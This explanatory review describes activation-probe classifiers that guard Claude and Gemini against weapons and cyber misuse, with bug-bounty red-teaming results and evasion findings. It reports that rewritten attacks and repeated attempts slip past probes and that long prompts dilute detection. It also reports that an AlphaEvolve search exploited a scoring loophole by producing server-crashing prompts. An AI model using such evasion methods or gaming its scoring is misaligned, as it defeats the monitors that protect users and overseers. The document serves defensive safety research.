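Training averages the classifier's token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. In live use, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the window. Both averages smooth out odd tokens but delay the response to real harm. With the sliding window, when tokens scoring 3 follow a long run of tokens scoring −3, the average first rises above zero at the ninth harmful token. For exchanges of at least 16 tokens, training skips the first 15 positions, which have no full window. The team didn't try training with the EMA, because the sliding window worked well and was easy to implement.

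### Why a harmless opening costs nothing

The second change was to give some positions more weight than others. The loss for an exchange with label *y* is

*L* = Σₜ *a*ₜ ℓ(*y*, σ(*s̄*ₜ)), where *a*ₜ = e^(*s̄*ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(*s̄*ⱼ/τ)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss at one position, and the weights *a*ₜ add up to 1. Positions that the probe scores higher for harm get more weight. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, plays the same role as φ in the high-stakes probes' softmax.

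A made-up exchange illustrates the weighting. Its four scored positions have smoothed logits of −4, −4, −4 and 4, so the probe scores the first three as harmless and the last as harmful.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.02 | 4.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has done what Anthropic wants, but equal weights give it a large loss for scoring the opening as harmless. With softmax weights, each opening position has a weight of about 0.0003, so that loss almost disappears. The same holds for longer openings and lower scores. As the score at an opening position falls, the loss there grows roughly linearly while its weight shrinks exponentially, so its contribution to the total loss goes to zero.

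If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the last position is a false alarm. That score gets 99.9% of the weight, which makes the loss about four times as large as with equal weights. The larger penalty suits live use, where a single flag can block the rest of a reply.

The probe can't lower its loss by scoring every position as harmless. If all four positions in a harmful exchange scored −4, each would have a weight of a quarter and the loss would be 4.02. To get a low loss, the probe has to give a high score to at least one position in every harmful exchange and to none in a harmless one. Weighting positions by the absolute value of their scores would not have worked, because the strongly negative scores in the opening would count as much as the high positive score at the end.

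The high-stakes probes used a softmax to combine token scores into one prediction per conversation. This classifier keeps a separate score for each position and uses a softmax to weight each position's error during training.

A probe could reduce this loss without giving a high score where the harm begins. The high score could come earlier, in response to something that tends to precede the harm, such as the style of a jailbreak prompt, or only near the end of the exchange.

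### Layers, losses and the cost of a probe

Cunningham and colleagues tested the design on Claude Sonnet 4. Their probe reads the activations from every layer, joined into one vector. They trained it on probabilities of harm from a text classifier they had fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, although yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the available training data did not help.

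The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included no attempts by these people. The team set each critic's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and then counted the successful attacks that each critic failed to flag.

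When the classifier read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Every version that read fewer layers did worse. The high-stakes probe on Llama-3.3-70B read only one of 80 layers, so it may have missed useful information, though the tasks differ too much to be sure.

Averaging and weighting in the loss also each reduced successful attacks. Using both worked best, and the combination beat two losses based on the highest score so far. Windows of around 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

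The probe outperformed the smaller of two text classifiers and nearly matched the larger one, which the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. That is impressive for a critic with a single layer of weights. But the test counted an attack as blocked if the critic flagged it at any point in the reply, even after harmful text had appeared. The team acknowledges that this may understate how many attacks succeed. The test also doesn't measure whether the probe flags attacks in time, and the training loss doesn't require it to.

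Reading every layer is still cheap. The estimate of about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on Gemma 3 27B comes from one multiplication and one addition for each number, with an assumed 46 layers of 4,096 numbers:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832

The figure of 8 billion operations for a guard model with 4 billion parameters comes from a rule of thumb of roughly two operations per parameter for each token. This rule leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text, and including it would widen the gap.

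The probe's one clear disadvantage was that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, even though all their thresholds were set to give the same refusal rate on WildChat. A classifier that rarely refuses everyday conversations can still refuse much more often with chemists and biologists, who are most likely to ask questions that resemble dangerous ones.

### Errors that the two critics don't share

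A text classifier can correct some of the probe's mistakes if the two tend to fail on different exchanges. To check whether they do, Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attack attempts by each critic's score and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's. All three critics were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference is probably because the probe reads activations and the other two read text.

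The team then combined critics by taking weighted averages of their logits. The Haiku 4.5 classifier and the probe together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. They also let through fewer than the Haiku 4.5 classifier did when combined with the other text classifier, even though the probe takes almost no extra compute.

This comparison has a flaw, because the team chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks on which it reported the results. A pair tuned this way can't do worse on those attacks than its better member, since the team could put all the weight on that member. The flaw probably made little difference for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones. A second possible bias is harder to assess. Anthropic's earlier systems were guarded by text classifiers, so many of the attackers had probably shaped their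 attempts to get past that kind of classifier, which would make those attempts easier for a probe to catch.

The 2025 study gives some independent support. In some of its cascades, a weak first stage followed by the full-size classifier slightly outperformed the full-size classifier alone, even though the final decision ignored the first stage's score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, with the first stage screening out harmless prompts that the stronger classifier would have flagged. The high-stakes study also found that most combinations of a probe and a language model beat either one alone. There is reasonably good evidence, then, that probes and text classifiers make partly independent errors. But all of it comes from fixed sets of examples, and someone who attacks both critics at once might find prompts that fool both.

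### The cascade on live traffic

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads the model's activations during every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads both the request and the reply so far. It then combines their logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

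Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2 and the system refuses, even though the classifier alone would have allowed the exchange. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −1.25 and the reply continues. A negative classifier score can therefore offset a weak alarm from the probe more easily than a strong one. Google's cyber classifiers for Gemini also use a cascade.

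The team ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means a system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, so more than 99% of escalations ended without a flag.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries and compares it with 0.38% for the original classifiers, an 87% drop. The technical paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged. The two measures should be close because harmful queries are rare, but readers can't tell from the 0.05% how many of the 500 flags were correct.

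The system uses about one-fortieth of the computation of a single Haiku 3.5 classifier that reads every exchange. An intermediate system, a cascade of two text classifiers, first reduced the computation by a factor of 5.4, partly through newer models and more efficient software. Replacing the cascade's first classifier with a probe then reduced it by another factor of about 8.

The factor of 8 follows from how much computation each stage of the intermediate system used. The first classifier read all traffic and used about 77% of the total, while the second read about 10% of traffic and used the other 23%. With a probe, the first stage needs almost no computation, and the second stage reads 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%. The new system therefore uses about 0.23 × 0.55, or 13%, of the computation the old one did, which is roughly an eighth. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add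 about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 to people who could defeat its classifiers. Testers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. Cunningham and colleagues call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it works on more than five of the eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Language models graded the answers.

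| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier in a cascade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

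The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and found one vulnerability, which took about 30 hours to find. No strategy worked on all eight questions. The testers attacked the probe directly, which the 2025 study did not do, and the result is encouraging.

The team calls the probe system the most robust it evaluated, but counts of 1, 2 and 5 vulnerabilities are too small to support a firm ranking. If the probe system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. They would find one or none about 48% of the time, assuming discoveries are independent. A 95% confidence interval for the probe system runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which includes the rates of all the other systems.

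There is better evidence that reading requests and replies together helps. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts against the three systems that do this, less than half the rate for the older system. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the systems guarded different Claude models. Before the last two campaigns, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers sample questions with grading criteria. Those changes may have made the newer systems' tests harder to pass.

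Skilled attackers can also do more than the bounty results show. No bounty hunter found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The team also found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

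Both text-only systems that read whole exchanges refused fewer queries than the probe system. The often-quoted 87% drop in refusals is measured against the original published classifiers. Against Anthropic's later version of that design, which refused 0.073% of queries, the drop is about 32%. These figures come from different models and periods, so small differences mean little. The strongest result is that the probe system needed far less computation than the alternatives, with no sign that it was easier to break.

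### Current Claude models

Anthropic still uses this design. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful cyber use. The probe escalates suspicious traffic to a separate language model, and the verdicts of both determine whether the conversation is blocked. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifts the relevant safeguards for a small group of trusted partners.

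For the cyber version, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, added examples that imitate jailbreaks, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which Claude acts as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. After a flag, the conversation usually continues, because on most interfaces a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the request.

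On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. This shows that a system can detect almost every harmful task and still allow a good deal of work first. The early turns may have been harmless, so the average doesn't prove that the flags came late.

Since June 2026, Claude has also assessed the safety of its own conversations as an additional layer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls the cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, the newest general model, strong, but that description alone doesn't establish that they include a probe.

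False alarms on scientific requests have remained a problem. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic) explains that when a biology classifier fires, the system sends the request to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic accepted the disruption to legitimate users because misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company changed the safeguards in August 2026, cutting biology blocks by about 85% while continuing to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests most of the earlier blocks had stopped requests Anthropic was willing to allow. Those blocks could have been caused by a probe, a text classifier or the policy they enforced.

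## Google's classifiers for cyber misuse of Gemini

Google runs probes on Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the research behind these probes in January 2026. They worked mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their probes read activations from one layer, halfway through the model, as it processes a user's prompt. Unlike the work on Claude, the study covers only prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several software projects, and a harmful request may be a single sentence within that text.

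### Attackers and defenders ask similar questions

People who defend computer systems need to know how attackers break in, so a security engineer and an attacker may both ask Gemini to explain a known attack or look for weaknesses in a piece of code. Cyber requests also resemble ordinary programming requests, which are far more common. A probe that reacts to security vocabulary would flag students, engineers and many programmers as well as attackers.

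Cybersecurity experts labelled the short harmful requests and a set of harmless lookalikes, called hard negatives. One hard negative is a question about how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The team also used synthetic conversations. The user in the harmful ones starts innocently and becomes openly malicious over several turns, while the user in the harmless ones keeps discussing security without ever asking for anything malicious.

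The training set was small, with 3,175 examples in the team's breakdown, only 41 of which are multi-turn attacks. The team deliberately chose test sets that differed from the data used for training and for choosing thresholds. For example, it set thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to code, then measured false alarms on coding prompts, which are easier to mistake for cyberattacks.

To compare classifiers across nine test sets, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one weighted average:

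*E* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is the error rate on test set *i*. Its weight *w*ᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic heavily because nearly all traffic is harmless. With the low weight on hard negatives, the team accepts some disruption to legitimate security work, and people who do that work might have chosen a different weight.

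The weighted error isn't the share of prompts a classifier gets wrong. A probe can miss more than 40% of one kind of attack and still have a weighted error below 3%.

### Ten harmful tokens in a long prompt

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens. A probe gives +5 to each of ten consecutive harmful tokens and −1 to each of the other 990. The mean score is

(10 × 5 + 990 × (−1)) / 1,000 = −0.94

With a threshold of zero, the probe lets the prompt through, even though it scored every token correctly. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is +5, well above the threshold.

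An attention probe can do better than a plain mean by giving harmful tokens more weight. In Google's version, a small neural network first converts each activation *h*ₜ into a shorter vector *y*ₜ. The probe then has several "heads", each with its own learned vectors *q*ₖ and *v*ₖ, and adds up their results:

Attention score = Σₖ Σₜ *a*ₖₜ (*v*ₖ · *y*ₜ), where *a*ₖₜ = e^(*q*ₖ · *y*ₜ) / Σⱼ e^(*q*ₖ · *y*ⱼ)

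The weights in each head must add up to 1, so every extra token takes a little weight from the others. If a head gave each harmful token e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of an ordinary one, the ten harmful tokens in the 1,000-token prompt would together get 60% of the weight, and the score would be 2.6. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same ten tokens would get 0.16% of the weight, and the score would fall to −0.99.

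The same problem shows up in the method for running an attention probe as new tokens arrive. Kramár and colleagues point out that the probe doesn't need to go back over earlier tokens. For one head, it can update the score *A* with

*A*ₜ = *A*ₜ₋₁ + βₜ(*v* · *y*ₜ − *A*ₜ₋₁)

where βₜ is the newest token's share of all the attention weight so far. This is a moving average like the EMA, except that the weight on the newest token changes. The probe has to store only two numbers per head, which keeps it fast on long inputs. But as the total weight grows, βₜ usually shrinks, and a harmful request near the end of a very long prompt barely moves the score.

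The team's first remedy was a design called MultiMax, in which each head takes the score of its highest-scoring token:

MultiMax score = Σₖ maxₜ (*v*ₖ · *y*ₜ)

Extra harmless tokens can't pull this score down. The second remedy combines attention with the rolling means from the high-stakes study. For one head, with a window of ten tokens, the score is

maxₜ (Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ), where *j* runs from *t* − 9 to *t*

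Here *a*ⱼ is the attention weight of token *j*, and *v*ⱼ = *v* · *y*ⱼ is its score. Dividing by the total weight inside the window removes the influence of everything outside it. The made-up prompts, with a single head, give these scores:

| Pooling method | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 2.60 | −0.99 |
| MultiMax | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 5 | 5 |

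### Why a maximum raises false alarms

A maximum never falls as a prompt gets longer, which also makes it risky on harmless text. Suppose that each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* tokens does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

That comes to 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Real token scores aren't independent, so the exact figures would differ, but a threshold that works well on short prompts can be far too low for long ones. The Gemini team had chosen its thresholds using short prompts.

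Averaging over ten tokens reduces the effect of a single odd token, much as smoothing with an exponential moving average does. It helps less if the attention weights strongly favour that token.

To test this, the team took coding requests from real traffic and surrounded them with code from public software projects. The resulting prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the attacks, the team placed a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last project.

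| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of the EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
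| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged most of the ordinary prompts. The probe that takes the maximum of rolling means did much better when missed attacks and false alarms were considered together, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

Most of the percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. If the set was that size, the mean linear probe caught two attacks and the selected probe missed seven. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 3.03% and 1.73% is only three prompts.

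In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long ordinary prompts, and its problem was missed attacks. This contradicts their explanation that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs.

These numbers may not apply elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the team had tuned its training methods for larger probes, and in a separate set of tasks its linear probe did much worse than ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear. Better training might therefore improve the linear probe, but averaging would still dilute a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Second, each test attack is a short harmful request surrounded by unrelated material, which suits a probe that detects short bursts of harm. A harder case would be a mild-looking question about a large body of code, where the harm depends on what the code does and who owns it.

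### The cost of training on long prompts

The attention probe failed on long prompts because of its training data as well as its design. When the team trained it on long prompts, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 1.17%.

Training this way took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts, mainly because of the work of moving activations. A million-token prompt produces a million activation vectors, and if each vector held 5,000 two-byte numbers, one prompt would fill 10 gigabytes. The full training set didn't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the team built software to load it in pieces.

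Kramár and colleagues conclude that a better design can largely replace training on long prompts. The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long ones. This helps developers who want to try many designs, because the 22-fold increase from training on long prompts would apply to every trial. It is less clear that a company should skip that training for the one probe it deploys. Training a probe is still much less work than training a language model, and the long-trained probe had slightly lower error rates on both kinds of long prompt.

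The more complex pooling seems unnecessary when a probe is used on data that resembles its training data. The team tested its designs on other tasks, such as sorting news articles and judging ethical statements, with Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. A standard attention probe was among the best on these tasks, with a median AUROC of about 0.98.

### Probes against prompted Gemini models

The team also asked Gemini models to classify the same prompts. The next table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro with two versions of the rolling-mean probe. The "MultiMax variant" was trained with rolling means but run with single-token maximums.

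| | Selected probe | MultiMax variant | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 6.71% | 12.75% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.12% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 22.01% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
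| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 3.58% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Weighted error, all test sets | 2.64% | 2.50% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the MultiMax probe beats Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest language model they tested, which scored 3.71%. Flash and Pro both have lower weighted errors than the probe, so these results don't support the paper's claim that MultiMax outperforms all the language models.

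The reported totals are uncertain. Applying the published weights to the published error rates gives about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the MultiMax variant and 4.1% for Pro, which doesn't match the reported figures. On that calculation, the variant has a lower error rate than Pro but a higher one than Flash, so Flash's lead over the variant is better supported than Pro's.

The results also depend on the choice of weights. In an earlier version of the analysis, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. The selected probe then scored 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%, while the MultiMax variant scored 0.95%. The team raised the weight because the lower one produced thresholds with extremely high miss rates. Overall, the best probes perform about as well as much larger classifiers on this mixture of tests, as the team says elsewhere, and they do so at less than a ten-thousandth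 of the cost.

Compared row by row, the selected probe was better than Flash at recognising known jailbreaks and at not flagging legitimate security users. But it was about twice as likely as Flash to miss an attack that developed over several turns, perhaps because it was trained on so few of these attacks.

Neither classifier looks ready to block users on its own. With a false alarm rate of 0.7%, a classifier would flag 7,000 of every million harmless prompts. That is about 14 times the rate at which Claude's cascade flagged live queries, though that system was built to detect different harms. The team also studied a cascade for Gemini.

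### Two thresholds instead of one

Claude's probe has one threshold for escalation. The Gemini design has two, so the probe can decide the clear cases in both directions. If *s* is the probe's score, the rule is:

- If *s* ≤ τ₁, allow the prompt.
- If τ₁ < *s* < τ₂, let the larger language model decide.
- If *s* ≥ τ₂, flag the prompt.

With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, a prompt scoring −6 passes, a prompt scoring 5 is flagged, and a prompt scoring 1 goes to Gemini to be classified. The system therefore uses the extra computation of running Gemini only when the probe's score is inconclusive.

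Kramár and colleagues found a better way to set the thresholds than placing them at equal distances on either side of the probe's usual cut-off. They start with the language model checking every prompt, then gradually assign prompts from the two ends of the probe's score range to the probe alone. At each step, they move whichever threshold adds the least weighted error for each language-model call saved. Sometimes the error even falls, because the probe is right about a prompt that the language model gets wrong. The thresholds can end up at unequal distances from the cut-off, which makes sense when a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss.

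This method sets its thresholds according to where the probe makes serious mistakes, so it avoids the weakness that the high-stakes study's median rule has when harm is rare.

A cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, that would mean sending about 2% of prompts to Flash. The error was lowest when a somewhat larger share went to Flash, which Kramár and colleagues give as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending more made the results worse. Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every cost, even though the team's cost estimate left out the tokens Pro uses to think before answering.

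The saving is convincing because it follows from how few prompts reach the language model. The gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the team chose the best-performing cascades using the test data. The team argues that this does little harm when only one setting varies. That is reasonable, but the lowest point on such a curve will still tend to make performance look slightly better than it is.

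A company with a fixed budget might want to spend an amount between the costs of using two pairs of thresholds. It could choose between the pairs at random for each prompt, and its average cost and error would then fall between theirs. The team advises caution because an attacker could resubmit the same prompt until the random choice favoured the attacker. Fixed thresholds avoid that problem, and the cascade with the lowest error never needs randomness.

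### AlphaEvolve's search for better probes

The researchers designed the rolling-mean probe by hand. They also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, tests the results and builds on the versions that score best. They gave it code for an ordinary attention probe and scored each new design by its errors. AlphaEvolve wrote and tested about 2,500 designs.

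On the search's own metric, AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between the original attention probe and a perfect one. Early in the run, it produced a version of MultiMax that added a learned weight for each head. Its final design uses both the highest and the lowest values across the prompt, and learned gates control how much each feature counts.

AlphaEvolve's final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the selected hand-designed probe. That difference means very little. Results depend partly on each probe's random initial weights, so the team trained 100 copies of each design and kept the one that did best on validation data. When the team simulated repeating this process, the hand-designed probe beat AlphaEvolve's 51% of the time.

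The comparison slightly favours AlphaEvolve's design, because the search received feedback on some long prompts, while the team set the other probes' weights and thresholds without such prompts. However, the search ran before the team settled on its final training data and error weights. The search found the MultiMax idea without anyone suggesting it, which is the clearest evidence for automated search.

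Some of the apparent progress was noise. A search over thousands of programs will favour those that scored well because of lucky random numbers, and Kramár and colleagues think this explains much of a large early improvement. They reduced the effect by training each program several times. Late in the run, the code also began to fill with comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts included a request for crazy suggestions.

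The team also used AlphaEvolve to improve its simulated attacks, but the search found a loophole in the scoring. A missing reply counted as a successful attack, so the search produced prompts long enough to crash the servers. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing reply as a failure. To catch such problems early, they recommend starting with short runs and tracking measures that the search isn't optimizing.

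### Attacks rewritten to avoid detection

The hardest test used attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to hide their purpose. Rewriting can accidentally make a harmful request harmless, in which case a classifier would be right not to flag it. To exclude such cases, an automated grader compared the main model's reply to the rewritten request with the reply that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original. An attack counted only if the main model's reply was at least as harmful.

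The selected probe missed 183 of the 431 rewritten attacks (42.46%), while prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 89 (20.65%). The probe had missed only 2.41% of known jailbreaks, so strong results on familiar attacks are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar ones.

Other probes missed fewer of the rewritten attacks, but some did so by flagging far more prompts of all kinds. An attention probe run with MultiMax pooling missed 3.94% of the attacks but flagged 43.97% of long ordinary prompts. The MultiMax variant of the rolling-mean probe missed 22.97%, close to Flash's rate, with only a modest increase in false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues preferred the selected probe because the variant's results varied much more between training runs.

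The final version of this test, which the team calls adaptive red teaming, involves little adaptation. In the original version, an attacking model had up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor and whether Gemini had given a harmful answer. The researchers ran this 20 times on each of 100 requests. They calculated that the attacker would have done better by repeating its first turn than by learning from feedback, so they used single attempts for the main results. The 42.46% therefore measures the probe's performance on disguised requests from an attacker who hasn't studied it. A more skilled attacker, or one with a better way of using feedback, could succeed more often.

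Simply repeating requests is already a serious threat. AlphaEvolve raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. If every attempt had a 26% chance, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because some requests are harder than others. An operator can also use failed attempts as evidence, since a user who triggers many flags is easier to spot than one who triggers a single flag. But this requires tracking accounts, which a probe that scores one prompt at a time can't do.

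The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and that jailbreaks got past every classifier they tested at least some of the time.

### Safeguards on Gemini 4 Argon

The January paper reports that Google had already deployed cyber probes in public versions of Gemini, but it gives no results from live traffic. Google has since released much more capable models. In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safeguards for one of them.

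Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report on that announcement, describes three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks in the model. The first analyses the request and the conversation around it. The second uses internal components to detect inputs that only seem harmless. The third monitors the model's reasoning so that the system can stop a conversation that becomes dangerous. The second layer sounds like activation probes, but the report doesn't use that term, so it isn't firm evidence that the 2.5 Flash design is still in use.

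Google has also dealt with part of the overlap between attack and defence by checking who the user is. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the company first released the model to selected security professionals through its Fairwind Program. Anthropic makes a similar exception for trusted partners who use Mythos 5. Vetting gives the operator information that the prompt may not contain. A probe with only the prompt as input has to give the same score to an engineer and a criminal who type the same words.

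## Forecasting harmful text before it appears: the AERIC monitor

A critic that waits for harmful text to appear will usually flag it after the user has started reading. Jihyung Park, Saleh Afroogh and Junfeng Jiao designed *AERIC*, published in May 2026, to flag it earlier. They were mainly interested in conversations where the harm is implicit. For example, a reply about self-harm or medicine can sound polite and supportive while it drifts toward dangerous advice, with no single phrase that reveals the danger.

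AERIC reads activations from the eighth layer from the end of Qwen3-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, open models from Alibaba and Google. It is a same-pass critic, so it needs no extra run of the main model. A fixed projection compresses each activation to 128 numbers, and three linear probes, called heads, turn these into scores.

### Labels that end at the onset

The hazard head estimates whether harmful content is about to begin. If *o* is the onset and *H* is the horizon, the label at token *t* is

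*z*ₜ = 1 if 0 ≤ *o* − *t* ≤ *H*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose harm begins at token 40 and the horizon is 8. The table compares AERIC's labels with the simpler practice of labelling every token of a harmful answer as harmful.

| Token | Tokens until onset | AERIC's hazard label | Whole-answer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 31 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 32 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 41 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

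Tokens 32 to 40 are positive examples. The activation that AERIC uses at step *t* reflects only the text before token *t*, so the main model has not yet written anything harmful at any of these nine steps. AERIC's actual horizon is 16 tokens, which would make tokens 24 to 40 positive.

After the onset, the label returns to 0, so a passage in the middle of dangerous instructions counts as a negative example, just as harmless text does. The hazard head therefore learns to predict upcoming harm, and something else has to detect harm that is already present.

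The onset labels come from FineHarm, a dataset that Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built for their own streaming critic in *From Judgment to Interference*. AERIC's training used 1,024 of its examples. The labels may not be accurate enough for a horizon this short. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security lab at Ant Group, a language model first labelled whole sentences in FineHarm, and the content words in harmful sentences were then marked as harmful tokens. The lab checked these labels by hand and found substantial noise. If a label puts the onset 20 tokens too late, all the positive examples within a 16-token horizon come from text that is already harmful, and the head learns to detect harm instead of forecasting it.

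### Evidence of safe help

A critic with only a hazard head tends to flag appropriate replies in emotionally intense conversations. AERIC's support head is meant to prevent this. Its positive examples are safe, supportive or calming replies, including harmless answers to harmful prompts, and its negative examples are passages from shortly before the onset of harmful text onward. A high support score lowers the overall risk score. Harmful text after the onset gets a low support score, so this head also covers the part of the answer that the hazard labels leave out.

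### Drift relative to the prompt

The residual head is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. Before the reply begins, AERIC stores a summary *p* of the prompt's activations. It then scores the difference between the current activation and that summary:

*r*(*h* − *p*) = *w* · (*h* − *p*) + *b*

If *r*ᵤ is the score for the unsafe answer and *r*ₛ the score for the safe one, the training loss is

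max(0, 1 − *r*ᵤ + *r*ₛ)

The loss is 0.5 when the unsafe answer scores 0.7 and the safe one scores 0.2. It is zero when the unsafe answer scores at least 1 higher than the safe one. The training data has 1,024 unsafe and 1,024 safe answers, covering 981 prompts, from a collection of conversations published by Anthropic.

The prompt summary has less effect on training than the design suggests. Both answers in a pair share the same *p*, so it cancels:

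*r*ᵤ − *r*ₛ = *w* · (*h*ᵤ − *p*) − *w* · (*h*ₛ − *p*) = *w* · (*h*ᵤ − *h*ₛ)

The head would learn the same weights if *p* were zero. The benefit comes from the pairing, because the prompt alone can't cause a difference between two answers to it.

The summary does affect the scores when the critic is running, because subtracting *w* · *p* shifts every score in a conversation by the same amount. The shift is downward if the prompt already points in the unsafe direction, which should make the residual score less sensitive to harmful prompts. The hazard and support heads don't have this correction.

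### One score from three heads

AERIC combines the hazard score *f*, the support score *c* and the residual score *r* at each token:

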